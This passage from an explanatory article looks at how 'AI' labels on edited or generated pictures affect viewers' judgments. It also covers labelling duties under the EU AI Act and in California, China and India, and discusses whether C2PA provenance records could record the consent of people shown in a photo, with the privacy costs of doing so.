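The labels helped a little with false claims beside AI pictures. Participants rejected 84.9% of those claims when the picture had a label and 82.1% when it did not. But people in the groups with labels were also less likely to believe *true* claims beside AI pictures, and more likely to believe false claims beside human-made ones. The researchers summarised people's ability to separate true claims from false ones as

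d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of true claims that a participant accepted, F is the share of false claims they accepted, and z converts each share to a position on the normal curve. A score of 0 means no ability to tell them apart. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. That difference is small and only just statistically significant, but it suggests that the labels did not make people better judges overall. They seem to have treated a label as a sign that the claim was false.

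Other studies also find that labelling some pictures makes unlabelled ones seem more credible. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed Instagram-style posts to 877 people in Germany. Labels made AI pictures seem less authentic by about 0.27 standard deviations, and unlabelled pictures gained about a fifth as much credibility as the labelled ones lost. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found the same pattern among 11,044 people. The gain for each picture is slight, but it matters because platforms leave so many fakes unlabelled.

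Results differ between experiments. In *It Works When It Works*, which used political images, labels changed people's beliefs about how a picture was made but not about whether it was true.

People may also still be influenced by something they know is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested this in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, using videos of people apparently confessing to crimes or moral wrongs. In similar experiments reported in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, a specific warning that an accusation video was fake only partly reduced its effect on how guilty the accused seemed. These experiments used videos rather than still photographs, but they give some reason to doubt that a label on Levy Armstrong's false tears would have fully undone the impression they made.

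### A trivial edit and a misleading one

An "AI" label is the same whether someone has removed a crisp packet from a photo or added a neighbour to a photo of a rally. The experiments above provide little evidence on whether viewers can tell such edits apart, because they mostly used pictures that AI had generated or visibly altered to show something false.

Indirect evidence suggests that viewers often take an AI label to mean that AI made the whole image. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found that labels made headlines seem less accurate, even when they were true or written by people, because readers assumed that AI had written them entirely. People who reacted to Khanna's photograph seem to have made the same mistake.

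People also disagree about which edits need a label. In the focus groups that Höltervennhoff and colleagues held before their experiment, a few participants saw no need to label minor changes such as background enhancements, because conventional filters had never had labels. Others wanted to label every AI edit, since even a subtle change might alter a picture's meaning. Some suggested separate labels, such as "enhanced with AI" and "edited with AI", though one participant worried that this would make the system too complicated.

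A label that described the change, such as "Karl removed", would help more because each viewer could decide whether the change mattered. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that labels should reflect whether a change matters to the audience, not just that software made it. Content Credentials can already record which region of a picture an edit affected, so a platform that kept the record could outline the part of the wall where Karl had stood. Software would still struggle to tell whether his absence mattered, because that depends on what viewers use the picture for.

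### Labelling duties

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires toolmakers to put machine-readable marks in AI-generated or altered content, and requires the people or organisations that use their tools to visibly disclose deepfakes. These duties began on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had a four-month grace period, which ended this week. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of global annual revenue.

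A code of practice published in June sets out how companies can comply. The code is voluntary, but Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026). The law firm Reed Smith reports that, under new guidance on the Act's disclosure duties, organisations should also take proportionate steps to keep labels visible when others distribute their content, for example through contracts with partners.

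Rijsbosch and colleagues explain that the European Commission's guidelines exempt standard changes such as cropping, colour adjustment and compression, but not inserting, removing or replacing objects, or modifying faces. Lena's editor would therefore have to mark the picture from which Karl was removed, but Lena would probably not have to label it herself, because the Act exempts purely personal use. That exemption would not cover a gym that slimmed a client's waist for an advertisement. For evidently satirical or artistic work, the Act requires only a disclosure that does not spoil the work.

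Other places have chosen different rules:

- **California** passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024. It requires large toolmakers to embed a hidden disclosure in AI pictures and to offer users a visible one. A 2025 amendment gives large platforms duties from January 2027 and camera makers from 2028.
- **China** has required both visible labels and hidden metadata since September 2025. Its rules penalise people who remove labels, and also those who label human-made work as AI.
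- **India** changed its internet rules in February 2026 to require labels on synthetic content, with an exception for routine editing in good faith.

These laws make it easier to learn that AI was involved, but none makes a label depend on whether the people in the picture agreed to the edit.

### A record of permission

Suppose the camera signs the wedding photograph, the editing software records that it removed Karl, the platform displays the full history, and every viewer reads it. Viewers then know what Lena did and which tool she used, but not whether Karl agreed, because the record would be the same whether he had asked her to remove him or begged her not to.

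A provenance record could include Karl's answer. An early version of the C2PA standard let people attach signed identity credentials to a record, but the credentials belonged to people who had helped create it, not to the people in the picture. C2PA's guidance describes "update manifests", which add a statement to a record without changing the picture. Lena could send Karl the finished edit, and he could add a signed statement such as "I agree to this version for Lena's profile, but not for the wedding album". The hash would tie his permission to that exact picture, so Lena could not reuse it for another edit.

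Such a system would suit actors and models, who already sign contracts for specific uses. It would be harder to use among friends. Somebody would have to confirm that the signature was really Karl's, and no signature can show that he felt free to refuse. Karl would also need a way to withdraw his permission, so viewers' software would have to look up its current status online, much as it should look up whether a certificate has been revoked. Golaszewski and colleagues found that many checking tools don't check certificates for revocation properly. C2PA made that check optional partly to protect privacy.

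Bystanders are a bigger problem because users usually cannot find them to ask permission. Platforms would block many harmless pictures if they treated a missing permission as a refusal. If they ignored missing permissions, the system would protect only people who had already registered, as with OpenAI's Sora characters.

Provenance records can also compromise the privacy of people who take photographs. Masnick (2026) retells a scenario from a report by the human rights group WITNESS, in which a documentary filmmaker records evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to send it to journalists anonymously. Her distributors require software that supports C2PA, and she entered her name, email address and country when she installed it. The footage could then reveal who she is, even though she never used AI.

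Leaving names out would reduce the danger, but a serial number, location or time can also identify someone. *The Birthmark Standard* (2026) proposes using camera hardware and a ledger shared by several organisations to authenticate photographs while protecting photographers' privacy. Letting people remove sensitive details also helps, but it can weaken the evidence. For instance, the Pixel's unprotected location field belongs to a part of the phone's provenance standard designed to let people delete such details later.

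Recording permission would extend these risks to the people in the picture. Karl's signed statement might tell everyone who opened the file his name, his connection to Lena and that he once stood beside her. If he wanted to be removed from the photograph because they had separated, he might prefer to send her a private message saying "fine, take me out". Lena could keep the message in case he later disputed it, but a stranger would have no way to check that he had agreed.
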